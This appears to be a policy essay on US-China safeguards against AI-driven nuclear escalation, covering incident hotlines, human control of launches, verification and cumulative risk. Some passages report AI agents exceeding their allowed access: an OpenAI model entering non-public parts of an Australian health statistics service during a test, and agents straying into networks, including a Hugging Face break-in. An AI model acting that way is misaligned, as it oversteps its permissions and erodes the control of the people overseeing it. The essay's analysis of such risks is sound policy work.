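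**What to report.** Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This sensibly keeps trivial faults off the emergency channel, but it might also exclude an AI agent that is present in a nuclear command network and has done no damage, although few incidents would be more alarming. They would also use other channels for clearly adversarial incidents that the victim attributes to a state. But a victim that mistook an accident for such an attack would then stop using the one channel set up to correct the mistake.

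The threshold may exclude incidents that a rival government would want to know about. OpenAI disclosed that during a test in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Because nobody was in danger, the incident would probably fall outside Karson and Koh's definition, but Beijing would surely have wanted to know if the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry.

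A requirement to report an AI incident "swiftly" sets no deadline. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers could work quickly because a government knows when it is about to launch a missile, but it may not know that one of its companies has lost control of an AI agent. If a rule required a full explanation within an hour, governments would either say nothing or guess, and a mistaken denial would make their next message less credible.

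A better first step would be a short notice that an investigation has begun. Tianjiao Jiang's proposal for a US-China military hotline would let one government tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, The Straits Times reported. Ruhl suggests that a text line could also let the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. This would suit the Chinese system especially well, because a junior official could confirm receipt at once without committing the leadership to anything. The sender would at least know that someone had received the warning.

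The public statements about the incident channel do not mention a connection to military commands. Karson and Koh would keep the channel civilian because political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military contacts, and events in August 2022 support their reasoning. Another IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would include military cyber specialists and adapt the maritime talks and defence telephone link to cover military AI in the physical world.

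The two proposals could be combined if civilians ran the line and each government connected its duty desk directly to its military command posts. Washington and Beijing would not need to negotiate this connection, since each could build its own. Without it, a warning could sit in a ministry while officers elsewhere prepared a response, much as the Norwegian notice did in 1995.

**Forged messages.** A false call can do harm even without AI. During the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, a caller pretending to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Voice cloning has made this kind of fraud much easier. In 2025 an impostor contacted three foreign ministers using an AI imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice. Officials can no longer treat a counterpart's familiar voice as proof of identity.

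Washington and Beijing have not explained how the new channel would authenticate messages. Encrypted text between dedicated machines would be a reasonable start, with a second route for confirming anything urgent. The choice of encryption has become more important since 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The findings do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, so a channel built now should use those or something equally strong.

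Encryption proves only that a message came from the right machine. If an intruder controlled that machine, a forged message would pass every check. The terminals should therefore be separate from the networks where an incident is likely, and two people should approve each alert. Daily test messages would also help, because duty officers would learn each other's routines and be more likely to notice anything odd. Neither government has said whether it plans such tests.

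## What agreed safeguards could do, and the case against seeking them

An emergency channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Specialists in both countries have also proposed rules that would apply beforehand, to make incidents rarer or easier to explain. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, admits that such measures would fall far short of "credible and verifiable assurances", but thinks doing nothing would be worse. The five main proposals differ a good deal in what a rival could check and what a country could gain by cheating.

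| Safeguard | Step towards war it would interrupt | What a rival could verify | What a cheater would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition of human control | A leader approves a launch because of a false alarm | Written procedures and perhaps exercises, but not the software | A faster launch, with more risk of launching by mistake |
| Ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) | A government takes a stray agent for the start of a nuclear attack | Intrusions its own defenders catch, but seldom who ordered them | Knowledge of the rival's nuclear forces, and perhaps a way to delay retaliation |
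| Human authorisation of major cyber operations | Two automated systems retaliate against each other | Almost nothing | Speed |
| Common incident categories | A government misreads an accident or hears of it too late | Reports about its own networks, which it can compare with its own logs | Secrecy about embarrassing accidents |
| Exchange of testing practice | A faulty system goes into service | Whether a method works, by trying it | The other side's methods, in return for nothing useful |

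### One phrase, two systems

Suppose two states sign the same sentence: "A human being will control every decision to use nuclear weapons." They then build these systems.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Officers see satellite and radar reports separately, with an AI assessment beside them | Officers see one AI alert with a confidence score |
| Options | Several, always including waiting | One recommended strike |
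| Time | Enough to question the sensor operators | Two minutes |
| Dissent | Duty officers and advisers can object | The alert goes straight to the leader |
| After approval | Crews check the order, and the leader can still cancel it | Software sends the order and fires the missiles |

Both states keep their promise, because a person makes the decision in each. But if test data got into the warning computers, as it did at NORAD in 1979, State A's officers would probably discover the mistake by telephone, while State B's leader would have only two minutes to decide and one option to consider.

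Washington and Beijing may already understand "human control" differently. Jiang describes the purpose of the human-control pledge as preventing "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, which secures the national leadership's absolute control. On that reading, State B largely satisfies the pledge, since hardly anyone stands between the leader and the missiles. The 2022 American promise to keep a human in the loop for everything critical to informing the president's decision would rule State B out. Jiang does not speak for the Chinese government, but this reading suits China's system, in which the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone can order a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

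An undefined phrase is also convenient for criticising a rival. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), a Chinese defence ministry spokesman was asked in March 2026 about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He replied that people must control all "relevant weapon systems".

A useful definition would specify how many independent sources officers must consult, who may object, how long they have, and how late someone can stop the launch. Neither government would need to reveal any code. Unofficial American and Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have made a start by writing parallel lists of terms, published as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Keeping the lists separate was sensible, because a single agreed text might have hidden the differences between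 them. Progress is slow, with ten terms added between August 2024 and January 2026. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls for working-level officials to settle what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice.

State B could publish State A's manual without changing its own practices. Outsiders might notice if its forces reacted suspiciously fast in exercises, but they could not see its officers' screens. A government that cheated would expose itself to its own false alarms, so it has less reason to cheat here than under most arms agreements.

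### Keeping agents out of nuclear networks

Some people want to keep AI out of NC3 altogether. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute, quoted in the South China Morning Post, thinks countries broadly agree on this. That is optimistic, given that the United States and Russia voted against a milder UN resolution in 2025. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) calls a complete ban unrealistic and argues that China and the United States should also consider the benefits of AI in nuclear systems. Sun would instead examine deployment and decision-making step by step to look for limits both countries could accept.

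A ban on autonomous attacks *against* NC3 is more modest, since each state could still use AI in its own warning centres. Its value depends on its scope. Sisson would reserve the decision to attack for humans, so a person could still order an AI-enabled attack on a rival's nuclear network. Fewer agents should then stray into such networks, but defenders who caught one still could not tell whether anybody had approved its actions.

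Jiang's brief suggests a wider promise, under which neither country would hack the AI systems in the other's NC3 or poison their data. Defenders cannot reliably distinguish spying from preparation for an attack, so the promise would have to cover spying too if it were to reassure them. If both sides had been keeping such a promise, an American agent found in a Chinese nuclear network would be either a mistake or a serious breach, and in calm times a mistake would be more likely. But each country's intelligence service would lose one of its best sources on the other's nuclear forces, and would be most reluctant to give it up in a crisis.

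Negotiators would also have to agree where a nuclear network ends. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many other networks feed into them. A government can tell its agents to avoid these systems and networks only if it knows which they are, and their owner will not hand over a list that an attacker could use. Jiang recognises that many of the connections also serve civilian or conventional military purposes.

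States could partly address this by naming types of facility, such as ground stations for early-warning satellites, without giving network addresses. Xiao has proposed something similar for civilian infrastructure, with protected categories and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

### A signature before an attack

American law already has a procedure similar to the one Sisson wants. The president must sign a formal "finding" before a covert operation can proceed. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) recommends an equivalent "AI Finding" for any AI system used in lethal targeting.

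In cyber operations, such a signature would restore the pause lost when two automated defences retaliate against each other. A defensive program could still block an intruder inside its own network, but would need a person's approval to attack the intruder's computers.

The written record would also help if Beijing asked about an agent in one of its networks. American officials could look up whether anyone had authorised the agent, which would make them less likely to pass on a mistaken denial. They could not prove to Beijing that no authorisation existed, and the record would not cover a private company's agents.

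A badly drafted rule would change very little. A president could sign one authorisation for a year-long campaign and let thousands of agents choose the targets. The rule would therefore have to require each authorisation to name its target and expire after a short time. No foreign government could inspect these documents, so each side would have to take the other's word. Obeying the rule is a small burden, because an attack that took months to prepare can usually wait an hour for a signature. Speed matters most in automatic retaliation, which the rule is supposed to slow down.

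### Shared categories and shared tests

Godek and Elmgren propose a standing US-China dialogue with four functions: agreeing on definitions, exchanging information routinely, setting notification procedures and reviewing incidents afterwards. Agreeing on definitions will take some work, since specialists VOA interviewed expected different kinds of incident to prompt notification. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test but might well fail Chan's.

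Sisson sorted incidents by cause, separating accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. This makes sense for a review, but in the first hour the victim does not know the cause. Categories for urgent use would work better if based on what the victim can see, such as which network the agent has entered and whether it is still active.

Jiang suggests modelling the review afterwards on the international rules for investigating air accidents. Civil aviation investigators look for causes to prevent the next crash, and leave blame to others. That separation would help two governments that hate admitting fault. However, the owner of an AI agent holds most of the evidence, whereas anyone can examine an aircraft's wreckage.

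Exchanging testing practices requires the least trust. MacCarthy and Schonander would have each country describe how it tests models before release, how it hires people to attack them to find faults, and how it keeps them inside safe environments. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful, without bargaining, and could check a method by trying it on its own models.

During the Cold War, American scientists told their Soviet counterparts about technologies to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a lock on a Soviet warhead also protected Americans. Sharing a method for keeping AI agents inside a test environment would similarly protect the country that shared it. Tests of hacking ability are riskier to share, because developers could use a good set of hacking problems to train a model to hack better. For nuclear safety, the most valuable information would be how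 each side tests its warning software for false alarms, but armed forces are probably less willing to discuss that than anything on MacCarthy and Schonander's list.

### How two navies did it

The best evidence that nuclear rivals can follow rules of this kind is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. During the 1960s, Soviet and American ships bumped each other and aircraft made mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while making close passes of an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew. Washington proposed talks that year, and Moscow accepted in 1970. Smith recalls in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions, because they treated the talks as a practical matter and kept politics out of them.

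The agreement governed how the two navies behaved but did not limit their size. Under its rules, as described in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012), captains had to keep clear of each other's formations and use agreed signals, and they could not simulate attacks or shine lights on another ship's bridge. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side had to announce dangerous activities in advance. If something went wrong, the navies complained to each other through their attachés, and delegations met every year to review the incidents.

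Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The agreement may not account for the whole drop, since relations were improving in 1972 for other reasons. It faced a harder test during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. The two navies had no serious incident, although Washington raised its nuclear alert level during the crisis. Fear might have made the captains careful even without an agreement, but the agreement gave them common rules to follow.

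The annual meetings are better evidence of how the agreement worked. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing that year's review. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how a Pentagon lawyer talked them out of it by arguing that the review was the place to complain. The delegation went to Moscow, raised the incidents and declined the lavish entertainment.

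John Lehman, the navy secretary, said in 1983 that when Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". He said the Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was praising his own navy's agreement, but he described changes on both sides, and the fall in incidents alone cannot show that both sides changed.

The agreement did not settle legal disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters Moscow claimed. The United States and China disagree even more about what foreign forces may do near a coast, which is one of Pedrozo's reasons for opposing a similar agreement with Beijing. Another is that between 2005 and 2009 most Chinese harassment came from civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. Pedrozo also objected that China's navy was too weak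 to treat as an equal. China had no aircraft carriers in service then and now has three.

Washington and Beijing have borrowed part of the model anyway. Their 1998 maritime agreement includes annual consultations and much of the 1972 text, but omits the signalling system the Americans and Soviets developed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. At the Hawaii talks in May 2026, the two militaries reviewed how well their forces were following the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, Anadolu reported.

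### Why software is harder to observe than ships

An AI agent's conduct is harder to attribute and predict than a warship's. A warship flies a flag, and when it cuts across another ship's bow, both crews see it and can bring photographs to the annual meeting. An AI agent has no such marking, its victim cannot see its instructions, and its owner can change them overnight. Even identical copies may behave differently because their prompts differ. A captain who behaved well last year will probably do so again, but an agent's good behaviour last year is weak evidence of how this year's version will behave.

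Civilians also pose a bigger problem for AI safeguards than they did for the 1972 agreement, under which two navies could control nearly everything that mattered. A rule for AI agents would have to cover private companies, contractors and hackers whom a government tolerates.

Drones are a better fit for agreed rules because people can see them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which governments would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. The 1972 agreement leaves a gap for drones. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, which would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew, according to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*.

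Gryazin suggests giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, as European states do for large conventional exercises. Jiang goes further and proposes banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, starting in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Outsiders could often locate such a vehicle but could not easily tell whether its warhead was nuclear.

### Which rules work without trust

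Some safeguards are worth having even if the rival ignores them. Suppose that observing a rule costs a government C and brings it a benefit B whatever the other side does. The rival's compliance would be worth G. If the government's own restraint makes the rival's compliance more likely by an amount d, the rule is worth observing when:

B + d × G > C

Requiring human authorisation for cyberattacks might have a B of 6, because it stops a government's own AI agents from starting a war, and a C of 4. With those values, the government should adopt it even if d is zero. Staying out of the rival's nuclear networks might have a B of 4 and a C of 10, because the government would lose intelligence. If G is 30, d must then exceed 0.2, which means the government would have to believe that its restraint made the rival more than 20 percentage points more likely to show the same restraint.

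These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why verification matters for only one of the two rules. If neither side can see whether the other is complying, neither can reward restraint, and d stays close to zero.

By this test, authorisation of cyber operations, incident categories and the sharing of containment methods serve both sides even if they don't trust each other. So does a careful definition of human control, since a government benefits from reading its own alarms correctly. A promise to stay out of the other side's nuclear networks needs verification, as would any limit on the capability of military systems. The narrower ban on unauthorised agents falls between these two groups, because a government benefits from controlling its own agents but its rival cannot confirm that it does.

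Lonergan assessed the September arrangements in November 2026, before the Shenzhen summit. In her account, both governments face a trade-off because they want AI's military advantages, from better intelligence to faster targeting, but worry about its effect on nuclear decisions. She judges the arrangements as confidence-building measures, not arms control. She considers the Cold War experience relevant, but expects the present rivalry and the nature of AI to create new difficulties and opportunities.

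That standard is fair for a dialogue or a list of incident types, but it would be too lenient for a promise about nuclear networks. A government that wrongly believed such a promise might search its networks less thoroughly or dismiss a real attack as an accident.

Verification carries its own risks. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from a distance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this history to show that governments decide politically how much doubt to accept. Inspections reassure, but they also give inspectors a chance to spy. If a government restricts access to prevent spying, its rival has more doubts and demands more access. AI makes this problem worse,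 because better analysis lets inspectors infer more secrets from the same data.

Daley's example is an agreement to declare large AI training runs, which outsiders might be able to monitor because data centres are big and use a lot of power. The same approach would do little for nuclear command. An agent that can enter a warning network may need only a few computers, and to confirm that it avoided such networks, an inspector would have to see its list of targets. Daley wants systems that reveal only whether a state is complying, but admits that nobody knows whether they would work against a determined government.

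### Objections in Washington

American opponents of agreed rules can point out that the United States is ahead in AI. Daley concedes that if a lead could become decisive and permanent, the leader would have no reason to accept monitoring. American forces have used AI in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, while China's military AI is largely untested in war, so the United States would lose more from a rule that slowed both. American officials who broke the rule would also have to answer to Congress, the courts and the press.

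This is a good argument against limits on capability, but none of the five safeguards limits capability. CNAS replies that the United States already has a published policy on military AI and can discuss it without giving much up. The objection still applies to the wider ban on entering nuclear networks, because Washington would give up more than its rivals if American agents are better at entering them.

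Talks could also leak knowledge. Lim and Kok reported that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Officials who believe this will hesitate to send engineers to explain how they test those models. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, argues that talks show Washington where China's AI is going and where it is vulnerable. But Beijing would learn about American AI in the same way, and the United States has more to reveal because it is ahead. The objection holds for tests of dangerous abilities, but delegations can leave those out and still compare how they categorize incidents.

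Others fear that talks would reward Beijing. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warns that a "stable" relationship could restrain American responses while Chinese pressure continued. Once talks begin, Beijing can threaten to suspend them, and officials who value the talks may soften their position on Taiwan or chips to keep them going. CNAS answers that officials can also use diplomacy to deliver firm warnings. The naval review of 1980 is a more convincing answer. The danger is real only if Washington is willing to make concessions in exchange for meetings, and the American delegation went to Moscow that year without conceding anything over Afghanistan.

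The objection that holds up best is that Beijing may not keep its promises. CNAS itself acknowledges China's poor record of complying with the 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. Harding sees growing evidence that China is also falling short on the purchases it promised in May 2026, and doubts that guardrails nobody can verify or enforce will meaningfully constrain China. He is probably right about a promise to stay out of nuclear networks. But rules that benefit the United States regardless of what China does would not be a mistake even if China cheated.

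### Objections in Beijing

Chinese officials can reasonably ask why they should discuss safety with a government that is trying to hold back their AI industry. Xiao points out that Washington wants to talk about shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and that Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies over alleged copying. If Chinese officials revealed a weakness in one of their systems during talks, that information might help American officials design the next restriction.

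MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks, and American supporters of tougher controls, such as the former official Chris McGuire, agree. History also suggests that export controls and safeguards can coexist. Washington signed the 1972 naval agreement while it and its allies were restricting technology sales to the Soviet bloc, and about two weeks after it began mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Safeguards can therefore still be useful while chip controls are in place, but the controls make Chinese officials less willing to share anything sensitive. Xiao sensibly suggests that governments avoid new restrictions just before a meeting, though Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit.

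China's smaller arsenal gives it a stronger reason for caution, because secrecy helps its forces survive. Any inspection that revealed how Chinese orders reach missile crews would help American planners more than similar information about the United States would help China. For now, this objection rules out intrusive verification, but it does not apply to the ban on attacking nuclear networks. That ban should be worth more to China than to the United States, because a country with fewer weapons has more to fear from an attack on its command system.

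Some Chinese experts cited by Jiang prefer a different safeguard, a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They argue that it takes much of the time pressure off a command system and so addresses AI risk at its root. That works if the state can ride out an attack and its rival believes the promise. It would work less well if China moved to launch on warning, because its officers would then face a short deadline whatever their government had promised.

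Beijing also fears that limits would preserve the American lead, and a cap on training runs would favor whichever country was ahead when it took effect. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, responded to American calls for a slowdown by saying "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal. The suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic's Dario Amodei, one of the Americans calling for a slowdown, has also written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

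The five safeguards contain no such cap, but exchanging testing practices could lead to one. If the testing methods became a standard, Washington might use it to declare Chinese models unsafe, particularly the open ones that anyone can download and modify. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would treat pressure on open models as an attempt to restrain its competitiveness. Both governments could avoid this by letting each side decide which tests to adopt.

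### Would leaders keep control anyway?

Other sceptics think the effort is unnecessary. AI Frontiers argues that no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and that autocrats are even less inclined to share such power. Horowitz adds that armed forces test their systems because they want them to work, and that leaders avoid limiting their own choices. MacCarthy and Schonander's account of the human-control pledge supports this view, since each government was going to keep humans in charge whatever the other did.

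On the decision to launch, the sceptics are largely right, and the pledge probably changed very little. It has some value as information, because a government that knows its rival's intentions has less to fear. But governments gave up nothing to make it, so it cannot reassure anyone very much.

Self-interest gives leaders more reason to protect their authority than to improve the quality of their decisions. State B's leader, for example, has complete authority but very poor information. An autocrat who distrusts generals might prefer software that reports directly to the top, because it removes people who could disobey. Fear of a surprise attack also encourages leaders to rely on automation, as it did when the Soviet Union built Perimeter.

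Self-interest does not keep one state's agents out of another's nuclear networks. The state that sends them gains intelligence it can use at once, while both states bear the risk that frightened defenders will mistake the agents for the start of a war. Each government therefore has a reason to accept more of this risk than it would if it were also responsible for the other's safety. An agreement could change that calculation only if each side could verify that the other had stopped.

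## Why the danger grows with time

A government whose AI agents stray near a rival's nuclear networks will probably avoid serious consequences this year, and probably next year too. The case for agreeing on safeguards soon depends on the cumulative risk of several governments doing this for decades.

### How a small yearly chance adds up

If the chance of a disaster in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. Getting through n years means doing this n times in a row, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

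1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* gives the example of a frequent flyer who has a 1-in-100 chance of a long delay on each flight. Over 100 flights, the chance of at least one long delay is 63 per cent. The table applies the same reasoning to a nuclear disaster. If the yearly chance of disaster changes, multiplying the chances of avoiding one in each year gives the chance of avoiding one over the whole period.

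| Yearly chance of a disaster | Total over 10 years | Total over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, steady | 5% | 22% |
| 0.25%, steady | 2.5% | 12% |
| Starts at 0.5% and grows by 5% a year | 6% | 65% |
| Starts at 0.5% and shrinks by 5% a year | 4% | 9% |

These rates are invented to show how the formula behaves. In the third row, the yearly chance rises too slowly for anyone to notice at first, but it passes 5 per cent by the end, and more than half of the total risk falls in the last 20 years. The ten-year column shows that experience is a poor guide, because a decade without a disaster would be about equally likely whether the danger was growing or shrinking.

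The formula also treats each year as independent of the others, which is wrong. A quarrel over Taiwan could raise the risk for ten years, and a near miss could frighten leaders into being careful for a generation. Uncertainty about p also affects the total. If p is equally likely to be zero or 1 per cent, it averages 0.5 per cent, but the 50-year risk is about 20 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if p is known to be 0.5 per cent.

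### What forecasters have estimated

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The paper also converted the results of earlier surveys into yearly rates, some of which appear below. The yearly rates in the last two rows come from applying the formula to the 2024 survey's results.

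| Forecasters | Event | Median forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons cut the world's population by a tenth by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
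| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The highest yearly rate is more than 40 times the lowest. Much of the gap is because a single bomb is more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity. But the two groups in 2024 answered the same question and still differed by a factor of five, and a sample of the American public said 10 per cent. Forecasts made during a crisis also vary widely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a paper on the pace of AI, collected forecasts of nuclear war from the autumn of 2022, during the war in Ukraine. They ranged from 1.6 to 17 per cent, though they did not all cover the same event or period.

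Nobody can check such numbers against a record, because nuclear war has hardly ever happened. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study ordered by Congress, concludes that expert opinion is often the only information available. The study committee doubted that any single figure for the overall risk would be useful, and thought analysts did better when they compared the risks of different choices. It also sorted the routes to nuclear war into seven overlapping classes, including accidental and misinformed wars. An AI incident could easily belong to several of them.

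The 2024 survey also suggests that 0.5 per cent is too high a starting point for the yearly risk of war between the United States and China. The experts spread the risk roughly evenly over five rivalries, including this one. A fifth of their total is about 0.05 per cent a year, or 2.5 per cent over 50 years. Only part of that risk would involve AI, and safeguards would prevent only some of the AI-related risk. On these estimates, the long-term argument justifies much alarm only if the yearly risk rises. However, very few of the participants came from East Asia or eastern Europe, so the survey is a weak guide to how Chinese and Russian specialists see the danger.

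The median expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25 per cent, and that reviews of each state's own systems for ways they could start a war by mistake would cut it by 20 per cent. Six policies together would halve it (second row of the first table). The superforecasters expected a slightly smaller reduction. None of the six policies was a rule about AI. The experts gave the communications network only a 15 per cent chance of being set up.

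### Could AI find the hidden missiles?

The yearly risk might rise partly because AI could help a country find the hidden weapons its enemy relies on to retaliate. Submarines hide in the ocean, and China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. Searching for them means looking for faint patterns in more data than analysts could read, a task that suits AI.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI will probably not take away this ability to retaliate. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help find them by combining sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes, and by directing underwater drones to follow up. But most such drones cannot travel far, many of the sensors would have to sit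 in waters the enemy patrols, and a navy can mislead the sensors by playing recordings of a submarine. Missing a single submarine would be a catastrophe for the attacker, since each may carry as many as 200 warheads.

Missile trucks are more exposed. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already has more data on them than its analysts can process, and AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would need to bomb. The defender has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and netting over roads.

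Finding most of the weapons is much easier than finding all of them. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99.9 per cent raises the chance of destroying all 100 to 90 per cent, but the attacker could not test that 99.9 per cent estimate by rehearsing the operation.

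By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the high cost of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than physical limits have. A country with a large lead in AI could make the hardware needed to counter them cheap by the mid-2030s. It could then watch the oceans with a dense network of radar and laser satellites, follow submarines with drones, and keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to shoot down any missiles that survived. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which puts missile defense at a disadvantage. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defender.

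That example requires a hundredfold fall in cost, whereas Pimpale forecasts roughly a tenfold one, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, producing and launching the hardware accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration account for the rest. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of this fall. Many production costs are really for engineers' time, and a satellite part that sells for $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

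Both sides agree that the speed of AI progress matters. If AI improves gradually, a threatened state has time to build decoys and quieter submarines. If one country's AI improves very fast, its rival may be vulnerable for some years before it catches up. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realised, because Moscow was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy adds that rivals would see a new network of ocean sensors but might not see better software for analysing old data. China or Russia could therefore never rule out that the breakthrough had already happened.

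That doubt can do harm even if the sceptics are right about the technology. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker. They reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

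States that fear for their weapons can build more warheads, keep their forces on higher alert or rely more on launch on warning. They can also drive their missile trucks faster, or give junior officers the authority to order a launch in case the enemy cuts their communications. These steps may preserve the ability to retaliate, and with it deterrence, but most of them make an accident, such as a mistaken launch, more likely. A rival that sees only the extra warheads and the higher alert may respond in the same way.

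The forecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues were less worried. The median participant did not change their estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe when assuming that missile submarines became easier to detect. The forecasters may have expected states to adapt without taking dangerous shortcuts.

The incident channel would do little about this process, because the process doesn't involve accidents. Pimpale suggests limits on satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. These might help, but the country in the lead would have little reason to accept them. Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, but neither had such a lead then.

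### Systems that are hard to change

The choices armed forces make now about AI will also limit what later governments can agree to. Suppose Washington and Beijing decided in 2040 that duty officers should always see satellite and radar reports separately. The rule would require no changes if both had designed their warning centres that way. But after 15 years of merging the reports into one alert, they would need new software, displays and procedures. They might also need to train people to compare raw reports, because the last officers who knew how would have retired. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, likewise expect dependence on military AI to be hard to undo.

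Nuclear policy has been hard to change even after its original purpose disappeared. As Trump said in Shenzhen, in remarks that Kang reported, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them." President Clinton's 1994 review of nuclear policy, three years after the Soviet Union collapsed, could have changed a great deal, but according to the National Academies it kept some forces on very high alert and preserved the option of launching on warning. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have removed multiple warheads from all their land-based long-range missiles. That would have made a first strike less attractive, because an attacker would have used up its own missiles as fast as it destroyed the enemy's. The treaty never took effect, and Russia abandoned it when the United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

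A new AI model for nuclear warning has to fit the old sensors, displays and war plans, and an armed force will want to test it for a long time before trusting it. Replacing it may still be easier than replacing missiles, but it will take longer than the overnight model changes that companies often make. The buildings and equipment last far longer than any model. The American programme to modernise nuclear forces, which the Obama administration began, was to run for 30 years and cost $1.2 trillion, so its designers are making choices now that officers will live with in the 2050s.

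Governments have sometimes reversed established practice quickly. In the late 1960s, after several aircraft carrying hydrogen bombs crashed or dropped their weapons, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air at all times. In 1991, with the Soviet Union near collapse, President George H. W. Bush took bombers off alert and promised to scrap all battlefield nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev soon took similar steps. Without such events, governments that want to change an AI system will be under less pressure to act.

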